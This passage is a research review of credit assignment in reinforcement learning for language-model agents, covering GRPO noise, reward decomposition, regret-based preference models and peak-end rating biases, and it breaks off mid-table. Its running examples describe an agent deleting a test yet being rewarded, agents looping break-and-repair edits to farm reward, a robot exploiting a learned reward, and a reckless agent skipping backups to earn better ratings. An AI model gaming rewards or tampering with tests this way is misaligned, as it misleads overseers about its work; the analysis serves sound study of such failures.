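A verifier is a model that judges whether a chain of n reasoning steps reaches the right answer. According to *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis (Guo, 2026), training a verifier on final answers takes about n / ln n times as many examples as training it on step labels, or 6.7 times as many for 20 steps. The main condition, "chain non-redundancy", requires that two models can give the same distribution of final answers while reasoning differently. Most pairs of language models probably meet this condition.

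Guo argues that this is compatible with the theorem of Jia and colleagues, because they train a policy instead of a verifier and their theorem holds only "up to polynomial factors", which allows a gap of n / ln n. Guo is right, but the theorem is equally compatible with no gap.

The bigger problem is that the ratio doesn't follow from the two bounds in Guo's theorem. With T training examples and a complexity measure d, they are:

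error with step labels ≤ d · n · ln(T/n) / T

error with final answers ≥ d · n · ln(T) / T

With 10,000 examples and 20 steps, the second is only about 1.5 times the first, and the difference shrinks as T grows. Guo also acknowledges that d may be so large for current models that the bounds are uninformative with realistic amounts of data.

The only experimental evidence is one ratio from MATH, a set of competition problems, where training on final answers took 4.8 times as many examples as training on step labels. The formula predicts 5.4 for the average chain length of 14.3 steps, or 4.1 after a correction for wrong labels. The thesis at one point describes the 6.7 figure as measured, but it is a prediction. The measured ratio supports an advantage for step labels on that benchmark, but one ratio can't show how the advantage grows with chain length.

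### Why one score for every action is noisy

Many training methods for language models never work out a reward for each action. In a policy-gradient method, the model makes a run, gets a score, and becomes more or less likely to repeat all the actions in that run. One widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each score with the group's average:

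advantage of every action in a run = score of the run − average score of the group

Suppose four of eight attempts fix the bug. Every action in a successful attempt gets +0.5, and every action in a failed one gets −0.5. If the eight-step run is among the successes, the wrong edit and the deleted test get the same +0.5 as the right fix.

These mistakes average out over many runs. A wrong edit that lowers the chance of success appears more often in failed runs, so the agent gradually learns to avoid it. Deleting the test doesn't affect whether the bug is gone, so the rewards and penalties for deleting it roughly cancel, although any one batch may make the deletion more or less likely by chance.

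Averaging can take a very large number of runs. If half of the runs include an action that raises the chance of success from 49% to 51%, it takes about 10,000 runs before the difference in success rates is twice its standard error. If the action raises the chance from 40% to 60%, about 100 runs are enough. Long runs are difficult because most actions make only a small difference, while the score reflects the luck of all the others.

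*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail score, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than with one turn. This is a rule of thumb, since the real figure depends on how much each action matters. In one setup the survey describes, software agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Zhang also cites experiments in which agents trained on whole-run scores fell into repetitive behaviour.

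Zhang found 56 methods from January 2024 to July 2026 that directly change how credit is assigned, including 31 for agents or a mix of agents and reasoning. Of the 42 methods Zhang read more closely, 32 try to deal with the lack of a reliable check on intermediate steps. Zhang doesn't rank the methods because their experiments differ too much to compare.

### Spreading the verdict over the steps

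Many of these methods give each step a share of the final score. They differ in how they set the shares, and most add an assumption instead of new evidence about the steps.

| Method | Share for each step | Evidence beyond the verdicts | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal splitting | The same for all | None | All steps contributed equally |
| Return decomposition | The change in the predicted return | None | Patterns in other runs apply to this one |
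| Reward model's attention | In proportion to attention | None | Attention shows which parts earned the score |
| Hindsight PRIOR | In proportion to a world model's attention | Unlabelled runs | People care about the steps that best predict what follows |
| Fresh continuations | The change in the average result | New runs and new verdicts | The restart recreates the original situation |

Return decomposition trains a model to predict a run's final score from the steps taken so far. Each step's credit is the change in the prediction when that step is added. In the coding run, the prediction might fall after the wrong edit and recover after the agent undoes it. This method gets information from the differences between runs, but it can't detect the harm done by a step that every logged run contains.

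*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the reward model's score among the tokens of a response, using attention weights from the reward model's last layer. Most language models are transformers, which calculate attention weights that set how much each token contributes to the next calculation. The paper compares this method with giving the whole reward at the end and with dividing it equally among the tokens. The table shows the average reward during training, so a method that learns faster gets a higher number.

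| Task | All at the end | Equal shares | Attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

Attention shares did best on all three tasks, though on summaries the difference was within the margin of error. In dialogue, equal shares produced most of the gain, which suggests that giving rewards earlier mattered more there than giving them to the right tokens. A language model judge preferred the dialogue responses from attention shares to those from end-only rewards 69% of the time.

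Chan and colleagues prove that their method is a form of potential shaping, so it can speed up learning but can't correct a reward model that gives high scores to the wrong behavior. The shares are all positive, so every token's reward has the same sign as the total. If a run scores 2 because the fix was worth 6 and the deletion −4, the method still gives the deletion a positive reward.

Hindsight PRIOR (Verma and Metcalf, 2024, *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*) applies a similar idea while the reward model is still learning. A separate world model learns to predict what happens next, and its attention weights show which steps its predictions rely on. Training then fits the reward model to people's comparisons while keeping the reward for each step roughly proportional to that step's attention weight.

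On simulated robot-arm tasks, the method averaged a normalised success rate of 0.66, against 0.56 for PEBBLE, which it builds on. On a set of movement tasks, its normalised return was 0.59, against 0.48 for PEBBLE. Equal splitting performed about as well as PEBBLE, so the choice of shares mattered here. When Verma and Metcalf made the attention term so strong that the preferences hardly counted, the agent learned nothing useful.

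Verma and Metcalf justify the method by arguing that people judge a run by the steps that best summarise it, though they acknowledge that people may not focus on the steps the world model weights most. Their experiments can't settle this, because a program made the comparisons by adding up known rewards, weighting every step equally. The improvement shows that the assumption suited the rewards in these tasks, but it is little evidence about human judgment. In the coding example, deleting a test may hardly affect what the agent encounters next, so a world model could give that step little weight even if the developer cares about it a great deal.

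### Going back and trying again

A more direct way to find out what an action contributed is to return to the moment before it, try something else, and see how the runs end. VinePPO, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, does this for mathematical reasoning. It stops at points within a solution, has the model complete the solution several times from each point, and uses the average result as the value of that point. Nobody has to label individual steps, but each completion takes computing time and must be judged separately.

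Jia and colleagues prove that each action's advantage under any policy can serve as its reward without changing which policy is best. Using the action's Q-value, the expected return after it, can change which policy is best. In the coding run, the wrong edit and its reversal have advantages of −0.2 and +0.2, which cancel. Their Q-values are 0.6 and 0.8, so an agent rewarded with Q-values could gain 1.4 by breaking the code and repairing it.

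New runs can also provide information that no number of old runs could. Zhang's proof of this can be illustrated with two tools. Suppose an agent always uses tool A when a hidden server setting is on and tool B when it is off, and every run succeeds. The logs would be identical whether A works under both settings and B fails when the setting is on, or B works under both and A fails when it is off. Trying both tools under the same setting would show which is better overall.

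That requires restoring the environment as well as the conversation text. For a coding agent, this may mean returning files, databases and outside services to their earlier state. Difficulty with such reruns was a concern in 19 of the 42 methods that Zhang examined closely.

Even a perfect rerun measures only an action's effect on the verdict, so it can't assign blame for deleting a test if the deletion doesn't affect the verdict.

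## What do people mean when they prefer one trajectory to another?

People may not judge behaviour by adding up the rewards in it, although most of the mathematics so far assumes they do. In one clip from the coding run, the agent edits the wrong file and then undoes the edit. In another, it reads the bug report and reproduces the fault. If the only reward comes when the bug is gone, both clips add up to 0, and someone who compares sums should have no preference. But most developers would probably pick the second clip, because it brings the agent closer to a fix.

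*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two explanations of why people prefer one trajectory segment to another. The usual explanation is that they prefer the segment with the higher partial return. The alternative is that they prefer the segment with the better decisions, which the paper measures by regret.

### Rewards collected or decisions made

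The regret of an action is the expected return it gives up compared with the best action available at that point:

regret of an action = V*(situation) − Q*(situation, action)

V* is the expected return from following the best policy from a given situation. Q* is the expected return from taking a particular action there and following the best policy from then on. The action's regret is V* minus Q*, which is the advantage with its sign reversed, measured against the best policy instead of the agent's own. The best action has a regret of 0, and every other action has a positive regret. A segment's regret is the sum of the regrets of its steps.

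Both explanations use the Bradley-Terry formula, but with different quantities:

By partial return: P(person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(partial return of A − partial return of B)))

By regret: P(person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret of B − regret of A)))

If every action has a predictable result, the values in the middle of a segment cancel, which leaves:

regret of a segment = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end))

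Someone who judges by regret therefore takes into account where a segment started and ended. Suppose every move on a grid gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Two moves towards the goal and two moves away from it both have a partial return of −2, so the first formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The moves away have a regret of 4, since the agent has wasted two moves and needs two more to get back. The second formula gives the moves towards the goal a 98% chance.

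In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In a second clip, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The table adds invented penalties of 1 for a scrape and 100 for a crash.

| | Heading for the wall | Escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Best return available at the start | 0 | −1 |
| Partial return of the clip | 0 | −1 |
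| Best return available at the end | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |

If people judged trajectories by partial return, they would prefer the car heading for the wall 73% of the time, whereas judging by regret would almost always lead them to prefer the escape.

The two explanations also differ in whether luck matters. A $2 lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1 million has an expected prize of $1, so buying it has a regret of $1, whether or not it wins. But a clip of someone buying the winning ticket has a partial return of $999,998, far more than a clip of someone who keeps the $2.

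People could also look beyond the rewards in a segment and still give credit for luck. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a third explanation, called change in expected return. This measure adds the segment's partial return to the value of its end state and subtracts the value of its start state. The winning ticket scores very well on it. When actions have predictable results, the measure equals regret with the sign reversed.

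### Same choices, different best actions

How much a learner can find out depends on which explanation is right. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action, which has a reward of 0, and a gamble, which has a 50% chance of a winning reward and a 50% chance of −10. The gamble is worth taking only if the winning reward is above 10. The table shows what people would choose if they never made mistakes.

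| Winning reward | Average result of the gamble | Best action | Choices by partial return | Choices by regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −0.5 | Play safe | A win over safety, safety over a loss | Safety over any gamble |
| 11 | +0.5 | Gamble | A win over safety, safety over a loss | Any gamble over safety |

People who choose by regret make opposite choices in the two cases, but people who choose by partial return make the same choices in both, so the learner could not work out whether to gamble from any number of their comparisons.

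If people judge by reward, the frequency of their mistakes reveals very little about the size of the difference in this example. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that they will choose safety over a win about once in 8,100 comparisons if the winning reward is 9, and once in 60,000 if it is 11. If they judge by regret, they will choose safety over a gamble 62% of the time when the winning reward is 9 and 38% of the time when it is 11, so a hundred comparisons would almost always be enough to tell the two rewards apart.

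Knox and colleagues prove that regret preferences are identifiable, meaning that with unlimited comparisons of every pair of segments of a given length, any reward function that reproduces the preferences has the same best policies as the true one. The proof relies on the fact that regret has a minimum of 0, and a segment reaches it only if every action in it is a best action. The top-ranked segments therefore show the best actions in every situation. The result holds even if people make mistakes, as long as they choose the segment with less regret more than half the time.

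Partial-return preferences don't have this guarantee. Besides the gamble, Knox and colleagues give a deterministic example, shown here with invented numbers. An agent can finish a task by a one-step shortcut with a penalty of 10, or by a two-step route. The route is better if each of its steps has a penalty of 4, for a total of 8, and the shortcut is better if each step of the route has a penalty of 6, for a total of 12. But someone who compares single steps by their immediate penalty, without error, will prefer a step of the route to the shortcut in both cases. If they compared by regret, they would prefer the first step of the route in the first case and the shortcut in the second.

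When people compare single steps by partial return, their choices also can't reveal the discount factor. Comparisons of equally long segments can't show whether a constant has been added to every reward, which matters if the agent decides when to stop.

The extra information in regret preferences comes from the rater, who has to work out where each action leads. If the rater gets this wrong, the learner can infer the wrong reward. Suppose the winning reward is 9 and a rater wrongly believes the chance of winning is 60%. They value the gamble at 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 10 = 1.4, so they prefer it. A learner that uses the true odds, and treats the rater as knowing them, will infer that the winning reward is above 10.

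### What people chose in a delivery game

To find out how people choose, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and taught them a game in which a delivery van moves around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and both ended the game. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road or $2 on brick. A coin added $1, and a roadblock subtracted $1. Because everyone learned the same rewards, the researchers could calculate the partial return and regret of every segment.

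After some practice, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers removed people who did badly on a test of the rules or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

Regret predicted these preferences better. The researchers used cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a formula gives a higher probability to the choices people made. Always guessing 50% gives a loss of 0.69. Partial return had a loss of 0.62 and regret 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 54% and 57% for the actual choice. So regret did better, but neither formula was close to predicting every choice. (Some participants answered "same", and no formula can get below 0.69 on those answers.)

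Among pairs of segments with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more. This is direct evidence that they considered more than the rewards in the segment.

The researchers then trained policies on the preferences. With sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret formula produced a nearly optimal policy more often than partial return did. With about 180 or more, both formulas always did, though the regret policies usually had a slightly higher average return. This comparison favored partial return, because the researchers had collected a second batch of preferences solely to help it. Without that batch, the partial return policies did worse than moving at random.

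The van's moves always had predictable results, so regret and change in expected return were the same thing in this game. We therefore can't tell from the preferences whether people were judging the decisions or where the van ended up. Participants had also just learned the rules and could see the whole map, whereas a developer watching a coding agent may have little idea what the best next step is.

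Several newer papers try to relax the assumption that raters know the best policy. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise between the partial return and regret formulas that requires less knowledge of how the task works. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a formula in which people add the rewards in a segment to those they expect afterwards. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a rater's view of an unfinished segment can reverse depending on whether they imagine it continuing well or badly.

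Two developers who see only the coding agent's wrong edit could judge it very differently even if they want the same result. One may expect the agent to notice and undo the edit, while the other expects it to keep building on the mistake.

### When a learner mistakes advantage for reward

Many training methods still assume that people choose by partial return. If people choose by regret instead, the learner can still find a number for each step so that the trajectory totals fit their choices. But these numbers estimate each action's advantage under the best policy, not its reward. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when an agent treats these numbers as rewards during training.

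Jia and colleagues showed that using advantages as rewards doesn't change which policy is best, so the agent still learns the right policy if the estimates are perfect. The best action in every situation then earns 0, and every other action earns less. The agent may also learn faster, because it finds out immediately whether an action was good. In simulated grid tasks, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience when it was trained on the estimated advantages than when it was trained on the true rewards.

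Small errors in estimated advantages can cause trouble when an agent can return to the same situation. Suppose the wrong edit has an advantage of −0.2 and undoing it has an advantage of 0. If the learner mistakenly gives the undo step +0.3, each round of breaking and repairing the code earns 0.1, and the agent could collect unlimited reward without finishing. If every such loop has a negative total, the agent will instead try to end the task, even when it should keep going.

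Knox and colleagues compared treating the estimates as rewards with simply choosing the action with the highest estimate, across 1,080 simulated runs. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the loops' totals correctly predicted which method would do better, and in the other two both methods were nearly optimal.

A partial remedy is to include segments that continue past the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for every step after it. This moves the highest estimate in each situation closer to 0, but not all the way. Knox and colleagues warn that agents still often learn an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of a task. Choosing the action with the highest estimate avoids this problem, but it is correct only if people choose by regret.

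The paper also reinterprets how companies train chatbots. A rater compares two responses to the same message, and training increases the score of each response without adding up scores over later turns. This ignores the rest of the conversation if the score is a reward, but if it is an advantage, the rater has already taken the rest of the conversation into account and later scores don't need to be added. The training code is the same either way. The argument is theoretical, and the paper's experiments are all in small grid tasks.

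### Teaching raters a rule

Researchers can try to get people to follow a given formula instead of finding one that fits them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways to do this in the delivery game. Some participants saw each segment's partial return or regret next to it. Others learned to calculate one of the two and practised choosing by it, with feedback. For a third group, the researchers changed only the question, from the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

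The table shows how many choices matched the target rule, first in the comparison group and then in the group that received the intervention.

| Intervention | People per group | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training in the same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
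| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In all four comparison groups, people's choices matched regret more often than partial return, which supports the 2022 result. This also left less room to increase agreement with regret. Showing people the numbers had a large effect for both measures, but it requires knowing the true rewards, and if those were known, there would be no need to collect preferences. Training people and rewording the question are practical, though the groups were very small. The significance tests also treat every choice as independent, although choices by the same person aren't.

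Participants found regret more convincing but harder to use. Those trained in the same game rated their agreement with the rule, on a scale from 1 to 7, at 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. When they moved to a new game, people trained on regret reported more difficulty concentrating and less confidence in their calculations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue explains why these participants' choices matched regret no better than the comparison group's.

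Getting people to follow a rule more closely doesn't guarantee that their choices will produce a better reward function. In the same-game experiment, people trained on partial return followed it much more closely, but the reward functions learned from their choices did relatively poorly, which the researchers attribute to the identifiability problem. Changing the question people were asked affected their choices less but led to better reward functions for both rules.

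Another experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that a good decision could have a bad result. The researchers varied the wording of the question to try to steer people towards judging paths by either regret or change in expected return. Neither wording significantly increased agreement with its intended rule. "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to encourage judging by change in expected return, made choices fit regret better.

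The researchers suggest deliberately collecting both kinds of preference. In the lottery example, preferences based on partial return would show that winning is better than losing, and preferences based on regret would show that buying the ticket is a mistake. A learner with only one kind would miss one of these facts.

### Whole runs remove this ambiguity

With complete runs, the choice between partial return and regret can stop mattering. Suppose two runs start in the same situation, both continue until the task is over, and every action has a predictable result. No reward is left to collect at the end, so V*(end) is 0 for both. The difference in regret is then:

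(V*(start) − return of B) − (V*(start) − return of A) = return of A − return of B

Both formulas therefore give the same probability. A developer comparing the eight-step run with the five-step run could be judging results or decisions, and the learner would treat the comparison the same way in either case.

Comparing whole runs makes credit assignment harder, because one comparison covers every step in both runs. Comparing shorter segments would narrow down which steps mattered, but interpreting each comparison would again require knowing how much of the future the rater had in mind. This problem is greatest with single steps, as in the earlier example of the thumbs-up for undoing the edit.

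The conditions are also stricter than they look. If a test sometimes fails at random, a good decision can have a bad result, and judging the whole run doesn't separate the decision from the result. This problem comes from randomness in the environment, not from the agent's own random choices. The task also has to be over when the run ends. A developer who dislikes the missing test may be thinking of bugs it would have caught next month, and a learner that sets V*(end) to 0 leaves those bugs out.

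*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses complete runs for a related reason. Its method trains an agent on a designer's reward function, which may contain mistakes, and compares the agent's runs with runs from a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. It then learns a correction to the reward of each step and repeats the process.

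The researchers used a program to generate the preferences in their experiments. Calculating regret would have taken too much computation in most of the tasks, and the delivery study suggested that comparing segments by partial return would be an unrealistic model of human choices. The program therefore compared complete runs by their total reward, which avoided that problem. The researchers acknowledge that this makes credit assignment harder, and they suspect that it caused some of the noise in their results.

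One of their tasks shows how this can go wrong. A robot waters tomatoes on a grid and gets a true reward only the first time it visits each plant. One of the comparison methods learned a reward function from scratch. After 1,800 preferences between complete runs, it had learned to reward every visit to a tomato, because runs with more tomato visits had always won. The robot then stayed at a single plant. The preferences had ranked the runs correctly, but the method credited the visits themselves instead of the watering of new plants.

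The repair method makes up for missing credit by assuming where the mistakes are. If the written reward function ranks two runs correctly, the method is designed to leave their rewards unchanged. If the ranking is wrong, the method is designed to lower rewards in the less preferred run before raising any in the preferred one. Without these two rules, the method gave high rewards to whatever the reference policy did. That policy watered only some of the tomatoes, and the robot stopped looking for the rest.

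With the rules, the method matched or beat every alternative by the end of training in four simulated tasks: watering tomatoes, controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. The designer's reward function supplied much of the information about individual steps that the comparisons lacked.

In the insulin task, however, the researchers split each 5,760-step run into three segments to save computer memory, and partial return and regret can differ for incomplete runs. The program could add up the rewards from a segment's 1,920 steps, but a person would have to judge those steps from memory or from a summary.

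## How do people turn a long episode into one judgment?

Someone who gives a long run a single score has to condense it first. Most of the methods described so far assume that people do this by something like addition. Psychologists have studied how people judge past episodes as a whole since the early 1990s, mostly using pain and unpleasant films, and the ratings they collected were not like totals.

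According to the best-known explanation, the peak-end rule, people judge a past episode largely by its most intense moment and its last moment. A related finding, called duration neglect, is that the episode's length has little effect on the judgment.

### Cold water, films and colonoscopies

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 male students hold a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, the other hand spent 60 seconds at 14 °C, then 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most students found less painful but still painful. The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the long one, even though it included all the pain of the short one and more.

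The students also turned a dial throughout to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by two points or more during the extra 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, 6 chose the short trial and 5 chose the long one. The peak-end rule predicts both results, since a student who felt no relief had about the same worst moment and the same last moment in each trial.

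On average, the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but their answers about length barely correlated with their choices (0.16). Kahneman and colleagues concluded that people often know how long an episode lasted but don't use that information.

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed 32 people short, plotless films, ranging from penguins at play to an amputation, in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*. Each film had two versions, one three times as long as the other. People rated their feelings continuously while they watched and gave an overall rating afterwards. A weighted average of the most extreme and the last of these continuous ratings predicted the overall rating well, and adding the film's length did not improve the prediction.

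Patients having a colonoscopy showed the same pattern. They reported their pain every minute during procedures that lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, and their worst and last reports predicted how they rated the whole procedure, straight afterwards and a month later. The length of the procedure had no significant effect. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (Armitage, 2025) describes a later randomised trial in which doctors extended some colonoscopies by briefly leaving the instrument still at the end. Patients in that group remembered the procedure as less unpleasant and were more likely to come back for another.

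### Peak and end against the plain average

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes from studies of this kind. Peak and end together correlated at 0.58 with the overall rating (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), which corresponds to about a third of the variation in ratings. They predicted the rating better than the first moment, the least intense moment, the trend or the variability did. The duration of the episode had essentially no effect on the rating.

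But the plain average of all moments predicted the overall rating about as well as the peak and end did. The two are hard to separate, because an episode with a terrible peak and a bad ending usually has a bad average too. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, Hsu, Propp and colleagues (2018) gave 401 people a tiring arithmetic task of five to nine blocks, each about a minute long, and asked them to rate their effort and discomfort after every block. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the rating people gave a few minutes after the task.

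| | Average | Peak | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discomfort | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.76 | −0.03 |
| Effort | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.66 | −0.03 |

Neither an average nor a peak-end rating grows with the length of the run, and for a reward model this may matter more than which rule is right. If every step is worth 2, a five-step run adds up to 10 and an eight-step run to 16, but a person following either rule would rate them the same. A reward model trained to treat the ratings as totals would assign less value to steps in longer runs. If people average, the designer can fix this by having the model predict the mean reward per step, but that wouldn't be enough if they follow the peak-end rule.

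### Where the peak-end rule does badly

Most of the early studies used short and fairly uniform experiences. In *From Experience to Memory*, Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019) used a more varied one, a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes that begins with a scientific triumph and ends with a murder and an attack on the viewer. Among the 40 students who watched it, average ratings predicted the remembered experience better than peaks and endings did.

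People also seem to judge whole days and holidays by their average experience. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of three national samples in which the time-weighted average over a day best predicted how people rated that day, while how the day ended mattered little. In another study it cites, the average was also the best predictor for holidays of 2 to 16 days. The peak and end of an event predict ratings given soon afterward, but the link weakens somewhere between three and seven weeks, as people rely more on general knowledge about the event and less on particular moments. Duration regains some influence when something draws attention to it.

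These limits suggest that a developer's rating of a session with a coding agent would be closer to an average, because such sessions are long, mixed and mostly undramatic. A session in which a command wipes a database would be an exception.

A larger gap between this research and the rating of AI agents is that nearly all of these people rated their own feelings, while a developer who scores a run judges someone else's work. Two of the early findings come a little closer because they involve judgments of another person's experience. In a 1992 experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people saw a series of discomfort ratings, supposedly given by another person every five minutes, and judged the whole episode. Peak and end accounted for 94% of the variation in their judgments, and adding duration explained only another 3%. They judged the series 2-5-8 to be much worse than 2-5-8-4,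 although the second has five extra minutes of discomfort. Three or four numbers are easy to remember, so forgetting is unlikely to explain this result. In the colonoscopy study, the doctors and nurses who rated each patient's overall discomfort also relied on the worst and last moments. These observers were still judging suffering, however, so it is an inference that people judge the quality of work in the same way.

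### When a bad decision turns out well

The end of a run also draws a reviewer's attention because it usually shows whether the agent succeeded. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision more favourably when it turns out well than when it turns out badly. Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 by giving 20 students 15 medical cases in which only the decision-maker and the result varied. Each student saw both good and bad results of the same decision. Some remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller.

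Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version of one case. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The case describes a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Either the man or his physician decides to go ahead. Participants had to answer questions about these facts correctly before rating the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

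| Who decided | Mean rating after success | Mean rating after failure | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.1 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The effect size is the difference between the two means in standard deviations, and both effects are large or nearly so by the usual conventions. Participants who said outcomes should not count in evaluating a decision also showed the bias, with an effect of 0.64, though the estimate is imprecise (0.21 to 1.08). These participants were a minority. Average agreement that the outcome should count was above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 in every group, so most participants were following their own stated standard.

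Suppose a coding agent cleans up a live database without making a backup. Nine times out of ten this works and saves an hour. One time in ten it destroys customer records, a loss equivalent to 100 hours of work. The expected result is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 hours per run, so the decision is bad regardless of the outcome. A developer who rates by results might give 5 out of 5 when it works and 1 out of 5 when it doesn't. That averages 4.6, which is higher than the 4 a careful agent gets every time because it takes longer to make a backup first.

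The reckless agent therefore gets the better average rating, and collecting more ratings would not change that. Luck averages out over many runs if the scores reflect how bad each outcome was, but the lowest score on a five-point scale can't show that a disaster wasted 100 hours. If people judged by regret, as in the delivery game, they would mark the agent down for the missing backup every time. But when Aiyer and colleagues asked specifically about the decision, the outcome still changed people's answers.

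### Evidence from conversations, searches and video

Researchers who evaluate dialogue systems have compared ratings of single turns with ratings of whole conversations. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, hired 32 online workers to read 40 conversations about film recommendations, with five workers for each conversation. Each worker rated three of the recommender's responses, moved to a new page without being able to go back, and then rated the conversation as a whole. (People had written both sides of these conversations, although the workers rated the recommender as a "system".)

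Relevance ratings for single responses correlated at 0.56 with the overall impression. A successful recommendation in the final turn counted for more than the earlier turns, and about 11% of the workers' comments mentioned a late success. Of the conversations that workers considered inefficient, 64% still got a satisfactory overall rating. The comments suggest this was because the user got a good film in the end.

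Studies of web search also link people's judgment of a session to how it ends. *Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction* (2019) found that satisfaction with a whole session was most closely related to the last query. *Investigating Reference Dependence Effects on User Search Interaction and Satisfaction* (2020), which used data from 1,840 sessions, found significant effects of both peak and end moments.

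*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) found the opposite order effect, with early turns counting for more. The researchers tried to predict which of two conversations a user had rated higher, using only ratings of the individual turns. The table shows how often their predictions were right.

| Who rated the turns | Plain average of turns | Weighted by position |
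|---|---|---|
| The user | 86.6% | 87.8% |
| Outside annotators | 66.5% | 68.0% |

Weighting the turns by importance improved the prediction by only one or two percentage points, while replacing the user's ratings with an outsider's made it worse by about 20. Outsiders who rated the whole conversation did no better than the turn averages, at 65% to 69%. For these conversations, who did the rating mattered far more than how they combined the turns. But the conversations had only about three agent turns each, so raters had little to forget.

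Other experiments on order have also had mixed results. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (2014) summarises experiments in which people gave more weight to late information when they answered soon afterwards, and to early information after a long delay. They also favoured late information when they revised their opinion after each new item. If so, a manager who appraises an employee right after a project would put too much weight on its last weeks, and one who waits a year might put too much on its beginning. These predictions come from laboratory experiments, and a real appraisal also depends on what the manager wrote down at the time.

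Video quality tests are closer to rating an agent in one respect, because viewers judge something outside themselves. Hamberg and de Ridder, in *Time-varying Image Quality*, had people rate a three-minute video continuously and also give overall ratings to segments of 10 to 180 seconds. In their model of the overall ratings, a moment's weight falls exponentially with its distance from the end. *Recency and duration neglect in subjective assessment of television picture quality* (Hands and Avons, 2001) examines both effects. In *Towards Perceptually Optimized End-to-end Adaptive Video Streaming* (2018), longer interruptions lowered viewers' final ratings, but beyond about four seconds the extra waiting seemed to matter less. However, a viewer can see a blurred picture immediately, while a developer may not recognise a wrong edit until several steps later.

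No published study appears to have tested whether people follow the peak-end rule when they rate AI agents' runs. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, however, Bewley and Lecue (2022) warn that people who watch videos of an agent may overweight the later and more intense parts. They defend the plain sum as mathematically convenient rather than psychologically well supported. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists order effects among the biases that could distort raters' preferences.

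### What a reward model would learn from such ratings

If raters of agents did follow the peak-end rule, a reward model trained as if each rating were a plain sum of step values would learn the wrong values for some actions. For example, suppose a developer rates two five-step runs by a coding agent. The developer thinks an ordinary useful step is worth 2, deleting a test −6, a clear final report 5 and a muddled one −3. The developer rates each run by averaging the values of its most extreme step and its last step.

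| | Step values | Average step | Most extreme | Last | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A: deletes a test, clear report | 2, −6, 2, 2, 5 | 1 | −6 | 5 | −0.5 |
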